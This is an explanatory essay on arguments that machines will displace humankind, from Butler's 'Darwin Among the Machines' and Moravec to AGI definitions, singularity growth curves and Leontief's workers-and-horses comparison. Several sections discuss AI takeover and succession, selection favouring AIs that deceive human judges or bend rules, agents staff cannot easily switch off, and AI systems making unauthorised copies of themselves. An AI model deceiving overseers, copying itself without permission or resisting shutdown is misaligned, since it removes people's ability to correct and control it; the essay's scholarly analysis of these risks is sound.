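# Arguments that machines will displace humankind, and the turning points claimed for it

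## What it means for machines to displace humankind

Machines displace humankind when they take over a role that humans hold, whether that is doing the work an economy pays for, being the dominant form of life on Earth, or deciding how the future goes. Writers have argued since the nineteenth century that this will happen. Many of them also name a turning point, a date after which displacement has either happened or become unavoidable. These dates range from the early eighteenth century to the middle of the twenty-first.

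The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made one of the best-known dated forecasts of displacement. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". That last phrase could mean that nobody needs human workers, that something more capable has become the leading form of life, or that people no longer decide anything important. It could also mean extinction, which Vinge listed as one possibility and not necessarily the most frightening.

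### Work, dominance and control

Economic obsolescence means that human work is worth less than it costs to keep the worker. Succession means that machines replace humans as the dominant form of life on Earth. Loss of control means that machines, instead of people, make the decisions that shape human lives.

People can become economically obsolete without losing control. A pensioner might own a dozen robots that cook, mend the roof and earn money doing jobs for the neighbours. No employer would pay for the pensioner's own labour, but the pensioner lives well and gives all the orders. A king has lost control if his ministers draft every decree, choose what he reads and carry out only the commands they like, even though he remains king. If software did the ministers' job for a whole country, its citizens could lose control in the same way while still going to work every morning, even if no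 rival form of life existed.

A dog with a devoted owner is a harder case. Another species dominates the dog's world, as machines would dominate ours if they succeeded us. Yet the owner plans the day around walks and pays the vet, and a sheepdog also does useful work. In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), Butler imagined machines keeping humans much as humans keep dogs and horses, while still needing humans to tend them. Whether the dog has lost control depends on how strictly control is defined. The dog gets most of what it wants for as long as its owner remains devoted, but it has no way to insist on it.

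The king, too, has only delegated if he can dismiss his ministers tomorrow and find others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise distinguish delegation from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its long-term course and every realistic way of regaining it. They separate this condition from human extinction and irreversible civilizational collapse, and people could survive and prosper in it. Handing decisions to machines does not amount to permanent disempowerment while people keep the right to decide, other options, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

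Cases like these show that the kinds of displacement can occur separately in principle, but in practice one might cause another. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and states serve people largely because they need people's labour and cooperation. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to heed its citizens, so economic obsolescence would tend to erode human control. On this view the pensioner's comfort is fragile, since it depends on property rights that somebody else has to enforce. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, argues that they all assume AI progress will continue without interruption.

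### A smaller share, or less than before

Decline can be relative or absolute. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them to workers, roughly the proportion that Kulveit and colleagues give for the United States over the past century. Machines then raise output to 10,000 units, of which workers receive 600. The labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, has dropped from 60% to 6%, even though workers' income has risen tenfold.

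This is relative decline, and Kulveit and colleagues still count it as a serious loss, because humans would have less and less say over what the economy is for. In absolute decline, workers would receive, say, 30 of the 10,000 units. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen even in a booming economy, if AI systems compete with people for land, energy and raw materials and push the price of necessities beyond what people can pay. Writers who compare workers with the horses that engines replaced usually mean absolute decline.

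Many striking statistics about machines measure only shares. If the human population stays at eight billion while robots multiply, humans become a smaller fraction of the combined total without anyone being worse off.

### Four thresholds

Writers attach their dates to four sorts of event:

- Machines match a human ability, which may be as narrow as arithmetic or as wide as all mental work.
- Machines outnumber or outweigh humans on some measure, such as head count, energy use, computing power or income.
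- Machines can maintain and reproduce themselves, all the way from digging the ore to building the next factory.
- Humans can no longer reverse course, even if they wish to. This is a point of no return.

Crossing one of these thresholds implies little about the others. A pocket calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but depends on people to replace its battery. Succession seems to require machines that can reproduce themselves, since machines that need human mechanics could hardly outlast humans, but machines can make workers obsolete while still relying on humans for repairs. A point of no return might come early, if people grow dependent on systems they dare not switch off, or it might never come.

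Crossing a threshold also doesn't require progress to speed up. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, formalised a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below it. Observers barely notice the rise at first, because differences among very limited machines are hard to see. When machine intelligence passes through the narrow human range, the same steady progress looks like a sudden jump.

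Most of the dates claimed recently are for when machines will reach a certain level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do essentially all the mental work people do. This definition doesn't specify which people it means, how well the system must do the work, or at what cost.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the method is now more interesting than the scores. It leaves out physical skill, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict automation.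 A score of 100% would therefore not settle whether machines had made people economically obsolete.

Other definitions measure how well a system performs tasks, whether it can substitute for paid labour, or how efficiently it learns new skills. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against each family of definitions. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the performance-based approach supported the claim. The economic approach was inconclusive without evidence that the systems were substituting for workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and another assessor might grade a definition differently, but the approaches clearly measure different things.

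A machine can also have either generality or skill without the other, as Musser explained in 2026 in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google uses generality as the test for AGI and so considers it several years old. Someone looking at the same machines who requires superhuman skill in every field will choose a much later date.

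### What a dated claim must state

A forecast that names a future date can be checked when the date arrives. When a later writer places the turning point in the past, the claim cannot be tested by waiting. Records may settle whether machines did something in a given year, but they cannot alone settle whether displacement became *assured* in that year, because that depends on what people could still have done otherwise.

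The deadline in a forecast such as "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it. Vinge acknowledged that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so he added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. However, he named no test for intelligence greater than human, so two people could agree on everything machines can do and still disagree about whether he was right.

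The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's "clairvoyance test", recommended in the guide *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, checks whether a question is precise enough for a clairvoyant to give a definite answer. "Will machines have ended the human era by 2030?" fails, since even someone who saw 2030 perfectly would have to ask what an era is. A testable version states which role humans lose, how that loss is measured, what value counts as losing the role, by what date, and who or what data will decide. *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, from Rethink Priorities, adds that a question should also state how to handle borderline cases and what to use if the chosen data source stops publishing.

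The forecast "In 2040, pay for work will make up less than 10% of US national income in the official accounts" is specific enough that a clairvoyant could say whether it will come true. But in the example above, workers' share fell to 6% while their income rose tenfold, so a forecaster who expects workers to become poorer needs another measure, such as what an hour's pay will buy. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't refute the forecast. Only a run of such forecasts can show whether the percentages were accurate.

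Prominent people still make claims that fall well short of this. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. Naming a test would have helped only in part. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests, so the truth of a claim with a pass mark of 80% would have depended on the set-up.

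### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Some dates come from a growth curve, and these depend heavily on the type of curve. An exponentially growing quantity doubles at fixed intervals. If it doubles every 100 years, it is four times its starting size after 200 years and about a million times after 2,000. It grows without limit, but there is no year in which it becomes infinite.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes 100 years, the next 50, the next 25, and so on, the total time never exceeds 200 years, no matter how many doublings occur.

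| Doublings | Size (start = 1) | Years needed if every doubling takes 100 | Years needed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 3 | 8 | 300 | 175 |
| 5 | 32 | 500 | 193.75 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,000 | 199.8 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,000 | 199.9998 |

The size doubles infinitely many times before year 200. The last column follows N = 200 / (200 − t), where N is the size and t is the number of years elapsed. At t = 200, the denominator is zero and the formula gives infinity.

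The difference lies in how growth depends on size. Sandberg gives the general rule as X′ = gX^φ, where the speed of growth, X′, equals a constant, g, times the present size, X, raised to the power φ. When φ is exactly 1, doubling the size doubles the speed, so growth is exponential. When φ is even slightly above 1, doubling the size more than doubles the speed, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. When φ is 2, the curve is the hyperbola in the table.

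A simple way to spot such a curve and read off its date is to plot one divided by the quantity. In the example, this starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after 100 years and 1/4 after 150, and follows a straight line down to zero at year 200. Yakovenko (2025) applied this method to world population in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* and found that the data kept close to such a line from about 1800 to 2000. After 2000 they bend away from it, as they eventually had to, because population cannot become infinite. The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had derived their famous 2026 date from an earlier fit.

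Exponential growth has no special date. To get one by extrapolating computing power, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as an estimate of the computing power of a human brain, and the date is only as good as that estimate. A hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a particular date, but it doesn't explain what will happen then. Roodman (2020) ran into this difficulty in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* with the world economy, which has on average doubled faster the larger it has grown. A model that described the past very well projected an impossible future.

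### The two meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity of a growth formula is a date at which it gives infinity, like year 200 above. In futurism, the word means the moment when machines surpass humans and the future becomes unpredictable. Vinge called it "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had used the word in a 1950s conversation about technological progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, but Vinge thought he was still referring to ordinary progress. Vinge considered superhuman intellect the essential part of the singularity. He expected such intellect to lead to what the statistician I. J. Good had called an intelligence explosion, a series of rapid gains as machines design ever more capable machines.

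A technological singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite. Vinge described the change as an "exponential runaway", and an exponential has no mathematical singularity. Sandberg counted nine senses of "technological singularity", from accelerating change to a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and found that few people, if any, thought infinite progress plausible. He also complained that critics dismissed the idea as unphysical because they took the word in its mathematical sense.

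One reading of the growth curves connects the two senses. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted curves of this explosive type to population and economic data. They took the date at which the curves reach infinity as a sign that growth would enter a qualitatively different regime around then. The new regime could be slower growth or decline, and the formula doesn't determine which. A date obtained this way is therefore not, by itself, evidence that machines will cause the change.

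## Machines as successors in evolution

The idea that machines could succeed humans as the dominant form of life is almost as old as the theory of natural selection. Samuel Butler, a young Englishman, sailed for New Zealand in autumn 1859, shortly before Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. He ran a sheep farm in the province of Canterbury and read Darwin's book with delight. On 13 June 1863, *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter "Darwin Among the Machines", signed "Cellarius".

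Butler had already explained natural selection to the same newspaper's readers in a dialogue of 1862, which appears in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). His example is the cats that settlers brought from Europe. The cats eat the quail and multiply until food runs short, and then only the strongest and most cunning survive. He compares this with the way careful culling improves a flock of sheep. Darwin came across the dialogue and tried to get an English magazine to reprint it.

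The cats and the sheep both change through selection, but a farmer chooses which sheep breed. Much of the later argument is about whether machines are more like the cats or the sheep.

### Butler's argument

Butler made his case through comparisons, but the letter contains an argument with four premises:

1. Machines vary, and some designs survive while others die out.
2. Machines improve much faster than animals and plants do.
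3. Machines will eventually gain their own means of reproduction.
4. A better-adapted line of beings takes supremacy from a worse-adapted one.

Butler concluded that machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He set no date and called the outcome "simply a question of time".

His evidence for variation and selection came from everyday objects. He called the watch a "little animal" descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and wrote that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. He also pointed to the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe, which was once a broad, flat foot that let a smoker rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it. The foot shrank over time until it was useless, rather like the human tailbone.

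These examples support the claim that machines have ancestors and that some designs die out, but people did the selecting. Pipe makers could have removed the knob at any time, and Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection works faster than natural selection. Clocks survived alongside watches because people still wanted them on walls and towers.

Butler's claim that machines change faster than living things is easy to accept. He contrasted the slow change of living things with the progress from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship launched in 1858. But the reason machines change so quickly counts against the rest of his argument. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?*, a 2025 philosophy paper, that technology advances in leaps because engineers can partly predict what a change will do. Companies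 also borrow from one another's designs. Living things mostly change through small, undirected variations that pass from parent to offspring. So far, then, rapid improvement has been a sign that people are directing the changes.

Being well adapted does not bring supremacy either. Humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total weight of mammals, according to Boudry and Friederich. Sheep contribute to that figure because they are useful to people, but their numbers give them no power. Machines that thrive because people choose them could likewise multiply for centuries and remain under human control. The artist Joost Rekveld, who reprinted Butler's letter on his website, doubts that even humans are supreme in any clear sense, since plankton, ants and worms far exceed them in total weight.

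### Who selects the machines

Butler accepted that people select the machines. He wrote that "subservience to the use of man" does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. A farmer who culls bad-tempered rams ends up with a quieter flock, and buyers who reject dangerous machines should likewise end up with safer ones.

In his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, Butler suggested why resisting machines might not work. The narrator visits a country that destroyed its advanced machinery long ago, and he translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded people to do so. The treatise argues that machines cannot struggle against one another as animals do, so people do it for them. Anyone who fails to promote good machines and scrap bad ones falls behind. A mill owner who hates a new loom may still have to buy it because a competing mill has one.

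The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, developed a modern argument along these lines. He starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

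AI systems meet all three conditions. Developers make many different systems, build new ones from the code, data and designs of the old, and copy whatever succeeds.

Web browsers also meet the conditions, as Hendrycks notes, and they do not threaten to displace humankind. His more alarming claim is that competition can produce machines with traits nobody would have chosen. Suppose one company forbids its AI agent to break the law, while a rival tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The rival's agent has more options and will tend to earn more, so other companies copy it or lose business. Similarly, an agent that half the office depends on will outlast one that staff can easily switch off.

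Hendrycks calls such machines selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. He says that an AI that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. This definition is broad enough to include the power loom, which also put people out of work. Showing that competition favours selfish systems in this sense is much easier than showing that it favours systems that will fight their owners for control.

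The better people inspect what they are copying, the less competition can override their wishes. Suppose half of AI agents bend the rules, and in each generation the rule-benders make 10% more copies than the others. Inspectors then find and delete some of the rule-benders.

| Share of rule-benders that inspectors delete each generation | Rule-benders among all agents after 10 generations | After 50 generations |
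|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% |
| 7.5% | 54% | 70% |
| 15% | 34% | 3% |

The numbers are invented, but under them either side could be right, depending on how many rule-benders the inspectors delete. The agents become tamer if inspectors delete more than about 9% of the rule-benders in each generation; otherwise the rule-benders slowly take over. Hendrycks expects AI generations to be extremely short, perhaps minutes long, in which case even a small shortfall in deletions would add up quickly.

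### The case that AI is domesticated

Many critics think people will select AIs carefully enough to avoid being displaced. Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) argued that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, and that few people want ruthless assistants. Owners could also give AIs incentives to behave well, as employers do with staff. The post also criticized Hendrycks for reaching an extreme conclusion without building a formal model.

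Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions apply to any breeding programme, including those that produced meek and obedient dogs. But the selfishness common in nature comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces. Hendrycks shows that AI meets the conditions, then draws a conclusion about selfishness that follows only if selection is blind. Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated when humans control its reproduction, and feral when humans lose that control. They consider AI domesticated because people decide which systems to develop and release. They think domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal AI.

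They also deny that competition necessarily makes products more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. The security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although some critics had predicted that competition would erode its standards.

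The comparison with airlines has a weakness. An airline's customers are on board if a plane crashes, so they have a strong reason to choose a safe airline. If a company's AI agent deceives the public, the company's customers may even benefit. Pressure for safety then has to come from the law, and Boudry and Friederich grant that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. AI has far more uses, and its engineers poorly understand how it works.

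A mathematical model of the kind that Marginal Revolution had asked for came from Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. In this model AIs design their own descendants, while humans decide how much computing power each AI's descendants receive. That allocation is the AI's fitness. The population after *t* generations is

y(t) = (QF)ᵗ y(0)

where y lists the amount of each program, F contains each program's fitness, and Q gives the probability that one program will design another. Each generation, the model multiplies every program by its fitness and then divides the result among the descendants it might design.

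Evolution in this model doesn't guarantee improvement. An AI could design a worse successor, which could design a worse one still. Harris proves that fitness will rise to the highest reachable level if it has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, one that keeps reproducing itself unchanged.

Humans allocate the resources throughout, so these AIs count as domesticated. Even so, Harris finds that deception can spread. Suppose human judges award computing power, and fooling them adds to the score an AI earns through real ability. An AI with 8 points for ability and 2 for deception then beats an honest one with 9 points for ability. Over many generations, breeding AIs to please people therefore selects for deception as well as ability.

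Boudry and Friederich had replied to the argument from deceptive AIs that it is circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Harris's result avoids this circularity because misleading answers score well in his model even if the AIs have no motives. He suggests awarding computing power for measurable performance on well-defined tasks, without relying on human judgement. His simple model leaves out communication between AIs and any adjustment they might make to human behaviour.

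Boudry's Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) discusses a paper by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The three researchers distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. Boudry agrees that an uncontrolled ecosystem would be dangerous but thinks it is further off than they suggest.

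In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can also go wrong. Breeders will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic faults hard to find. For example, a fault that appears once in a million tasks has a 99% chance of escaping a test of 10,000 tasks. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) support the distinction between breeders and ecosystems but warn that regulators can't act on it until someone defines measurable thresholds.

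The claim that AI is domesticated is therefore about who has the power to select. It doesn't establish that people can see what they are selecting, and on that point the arguments of Harris and of Müller and colleagues are stronger.

### Whether machines can reproduce without people

Butler's letter is inconsistent about reproduction. He wrote that attending to the birth of machines "will remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, since this would be in people's interest. He noted that machines already helped to make other machines, but said the days of "flirtation, courtship, and matrimony" between them seemed very remote.

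"The Book of the Machines" argues that humans could be part of the machines' reproductive system, just as the bumblebee is part of red clover's. Clover depends on the bee to reproduce, yet nobody says that it has no reproductive system. The biology is sound, but people, unlike bees, can at least try to agree to stop, which gives them some power over whether the machines reproduce.

How much power they retain differs between software and hardware. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which AI systems exploited weaknesses in host computers to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues think this ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they don't claim that evolution produced it.

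Machines that copy themselves can evolve only if the copies vary in ways they can pass on. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models reproduced with inherited variation, and selection made them better at copying themselves. But most mutations fell in the program code and were lethal. The experiment selected only for copying, so a lineage that learned to copy itself perfectly would stop evolving. Self-copying software can evolve, but these experiments are a long way from producing a new dominant form of life.

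An AI that could deliberately revise its own design would avoid most of the lethal errors that mutation causes, and Harris's model assumes designers of this kind. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would be directing its own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But machines that planned their own descendants could still displace humans without blind selection.

A copied program needs an existing computer to run on. To make the chips for a new one, people mine and purify raw materials, build lithography machines with parts from many countries, and run chemical works and fabrication plants. The finished computer needs electricity from power stations, which need their own fuel, spare parts and repair crews. Machines do much of the work at every stage, but no set of machines carries out the whole process without human help. In April 2026, Harris still treated human control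 of computing resources as a fact.

Butler's concession therefore no longer holds for software, but it still holds for chips, power and factories. Software could survive outside human control without its own factories, as rats live in cities that people built. It could do great damage, but if humans were gone, it would disappear when the last computers stopped working. To replace humans fully, machines would also have to take over the industrial chain, from mines to power stations.

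### Machines as limbs

Two years after his letter, Butler wrote to *The Press* again to refute it. He called the new piece "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "drunken night-time study", and introduced it as the product of a late glass of whisky and water. He now thought it was a mistake to treat machines as creatures in their own right, as "a previous correspondent of this paper" (Butler himself) had done.

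On this second view, machines are limbs that people wear outside their bodies. An umbrella is an organ for keeping dry, and a pocket-book holds part of its owner's memory. A train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". Other animals must wait many generations for their bodies to change, whereas humans can add a new limb whenever they invent one. In *Erewhon*, a second fictional writer makes this case in reply to "The Book of the Machines" but loses, and the Erewhonians destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

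If machines are limbs, they are part of us and so cannot succeed us. This theory suits tools that do nothing until someone picks them up. It is less convincing for an AI agent that copies itself without permission, because a limb is something its owner can direct. Whether machines remain part of us therefore depends on how much control we keep over them.

Butler also noticed that some people have more of these limbs than others. A rich man can cross the world whenever he likes and a poor man can't, so Butler jokingly called the Rothschilds "the most astonishing organisms that the world has ever yet seen". This inequality makes the theory less reassuring. If a factory owner's new limb does a weaver's job, the weaver has lost a role to a machine, even though the machine has no independent life.

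A modern relative of the limb theory treats humans and AI as possible parts of one larger organism. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* examines whether they could form a new unit on which selection acts. This kind of transition has happened before. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria and can no longer live alone. In a similar merger with AI, the human part might survive but lose its independence, so the result would be neither succession nor simple tool use.

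### How seriously Butler meant it

Butler may not have meant his letter seriously, since he refuted it himself and it contains many jokes. He assures readers that humans will be happier as the machines' domestic animals, and supports this by claiming that our taste for meat has made animals happier too. He ends by demanding the destruction of every machine.

When *Erewhon* appeared, some reviewers thought the chapters on machines were meant to make Darwin's theory look absurd. Butler denied this in the preface to the second edition, in June 1872, and expressed "the most profound admiration" for the theory. He added that he was surprised no reviewer had identified the book at which "such an example of the specious misuse of analogy" was really aimed. A month earlier he had told Darwin in a letter that he meant *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the bishop Joseph Butler defended Christianity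 by comparing it with the natural world. On this account, the machine chapters parody argument by analogy, and Samuel Butler knew their reasoning was faulty.

Yet he spent years on the idea. He enlarged the letter for a London paper in 1865 and rewrote it for *Erewhon*. In the preface to the revised edition of 1901, he recalled that the second article had treated machines "from a different point of view", and that this had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed "to be quite sound". If he believed either of his arguments, it was probably the one about limbs.

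Later readers tended to take the successor argument more seriously than Butler did. Lewis Mumford, the American critic of technology, discussed Butler's letter in *The Pentagon of Power* (1970). According to Rekveld, Mumford thought that only the closing call for destruction should be read with some scepticism. The historian George Dyson borrowed the letter's title for his book *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), which connects Butler with early computing and experiments in artificial life. Dyson saw the growing network of computers as the beginnings of a mind that people might be unable to recognise or understand.

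Dyson's version of succession is harder to test than Butler's. We would see Butler's machines take charge, but we could not tell whether there was a mind too strange for us to recognise. Butler's argument has to be judged on its premises about selection and reproduction rather than on his intentions, since a parody can contain a good argument.

### Moravec and the children of the mind

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, revived the evolutionary argument in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed its central idea from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who had proposed that life began with clay crystals. As a crystal grows, new layers can copy the irregularities in older ones, so crystals might have inherited features and evolved. In this theory, organic molecules came to assist some crystals, then became better at storing information until they could reproduce without the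 clay. Cairns-Smith called this change a genetic takeover.

In *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway*, a chapter in a collection on artificial life, Moravec (1989) argued that a second takeover had begun. Our ancestors once passed on almost everything through their genes, but humans also pass on a vast culture, stored in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needed people to maintain it, Moravec wrote. He expected that once machines could manage "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help", culture would be able to evolve without human biology, and the takeover would be complete.

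Moravec improves on Butler by explaining how machines might displace humans without a contest between two species. In Cairns-Smith's story, the clay became unnecessary. But Moravec's argument rests on the same premise about reproduction, and his precedent is uncertain, because the clay theory is a hypothesis about events that nobody has been able to observe. The theory illustrates how a takeover could work, but it doesn't make a takeover by machines likely.

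Moravec also thought that people should welcome the change. He saw the machines as our descendants in every way that matters, and thought parents can be glad when their children surpass them. In *Superhumanism*, a profile for *Wired*, Platt (1995) reported that Moravec expected robots to match human intelligence by 2040 and then to displace humans as the dominant form of life. The robots would inherit values from their makers and preserve humanity by simulating its civilisation in great detail. A passage accompanying Rasmus's review of the book describes the future as "not oblivion" but what Moravec called postbiological.

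Hendrycks cites several prominent people in technology with similar views, including Google co-founder Larry Page. The physicist Max Tegmark described Page as believing that digital life is a natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", and that this is fine because they are part of a grander scheme.

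Hendrycks replies that these thinkers confuse evolution with progress. Natural selection favours whatever spreads, and it has left us with xenophobia and an appetite for sugar that harms us when food is plentiful. It could be just as bad for the machines, by trapping them in endless arms races with one another. He adds that even someone who wants machines to fill the universe has no reason to rush, because a delay would lose at most a few galaxies a year, whereas a careless start could ruin everything. This argument supports caution, but it doesn't show that succession would be bad if it went well.

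A more serious problem is that Moravec expects machines to escape human control and evolve freely, yet keep human values. If Hendrycks is right about competition, those values will last only as long as they help machines to spread. Even without competition, Harris notes, an advanced AI might design an immediate successor that has little in common with it. The machines that inherited the Earth might therefore not be our children in Moravec's sense, even if the first ones were.

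Even a close resemblance would not by itself justify the welcome. Parents are glad when their children surpass them partly because the children have lives of their own to enjoy, so Moravec's argument requires machines that can enjoy something. Parents also do not ordinarily have to give up their place in the world for their children to flourish. To defend succession, rather than just the creation of new minds, Moravec would have to explain why humans and machines could not both have a future.

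## The comparison between workers and horses

People could become economically obsolete even if machines never reproduced themselves or became a rival form of life. Tractors made the farm horse obsolete, and economists have debated since the 1970s whether computers will do the same to workers.

### From the steam shovel to the tractor

The economic argument is older than the comparison with horses. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Cybernetics* (1948), called the first industrial revolution "the devaluation of the human arm by the competition of machinery". He expected the next one to devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* reprints the passage, in which Wiener adds that no labourer with a pick and shovel could live on pay low enough to compete with a steam shovel. The machine reduces the value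 of the labourer's work below his living costs without making him any worse at digging.

Wiener thought office workers were no safer, writing in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that the machine "plays no favorites" between manual and white-collar labour. According to Time's *Come the Revolution*, he also warned an audience of managers that automatic factories might arrive too quickly for society to absorb the people they replaced. He thought this very likely if there was a third world war.

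Wassily Leontief, who won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for his method of tracing how industries use one another's products, introduced the comparison between workers and horses. Later writers usually date it to 1983, although Tim H, an economist who posts on the forum LessWrong, puts it in 1966. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) was already using horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. If a farm's harvest stays the same while tractors replace its horses, the harvest per horse rises, so the horses seem to become more productive as the farmer gets rid of them. In the same article he wrote that "human beings are not horses; they can reason", and that in a democracy they can vote.

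He made the full comparison in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints at length. Leontief wrote that people's importance in production "is bound to diminish", just as horses had mattered less and less on farms until tractors replaced them altogether. His argument has four premises:

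1. A machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions.
2. A worker who loses a job in one industry may find no work in another, as happened to horses.
3. Lower wages only delay replacement. Cutting a horse's oats could have delayed the tractor for a while, but tractors kept improving, and rations can't fall below what a horse needs.
4. Service industries will absorb displaced workers only for a time, because their share of the economy can't keep growing and machines are entering them too.

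Leontief's one exception to the argument was creative imagination. He thought that machines seemed unable to replace it, but that only a few outstanding people could make a living from it.

He expected people to use politics to avoid ending up like horses. He joked that if horses could have joined the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress might have put 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged the cost to the military budget. In a newsletter article of April 1983, which Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes, he wrote that replacing horses had caused no political problem "since horses don't vote". He proposed shorter working hours for people, with payments from outside the labour market to make up the lost wages.

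### What became of Leontief's fears

In a *Scientific American* essay in September 1982, Leontief described a "chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next. American unemployment stayed above 10% from that month to June 1983. The increase from cycle to cycle then stopped. Conversable Economist counts several later periods with unemployment at 5.5% or lower, and in 2019 the rate reached its lowest level in half a century. Leontief also expected the forces that once raised wages to start pushing them down. Median pay has not fallen in real terms, although it has grown slowly.

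Leontief's later work was less gloomy. In a 1986 book, he and Duchin modelled the effects of computers on manufacturing, offices, schools and health care. They concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000, provided the economy adapted successfully.

Leontief's worry about who would benefit has held up better, since incomes did become more unequal. To show how the change could go well, he described an Iowa farm family who worked far fewer hours than they had fifty years earlier but lived much better, because they now earned most of their income from their machinery. Conversable Economist points out that the example leaves out most farm families, who left the land as farming's share of American workers fell from 25–30% to 2–3% over those fifty years.

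Sceptics often point to earlier false alarms. In *Does More Technology Create Unemployment?*, Mabry and Sharplin (1986) recalled that the business leader John Snyder had said in 1965 that automation was eliminating more than 40,000 American jobs a week. At that rate, about 40 million jobs would have disappeared over the next nineteen years, yet total employment rose sharply. Snyder's figure could still have been right, since new jobs may have outnumbered those eliminated.

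Mabry and Sharplin also argued that human wants are unlimited, so a free economy will always have work for anyone who wants it. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), replied that demand for transport grew enormously in the twentieth century but did almost nothing for horses. Even if unlimited wants mean there will always be more to produce, machines might produce it.

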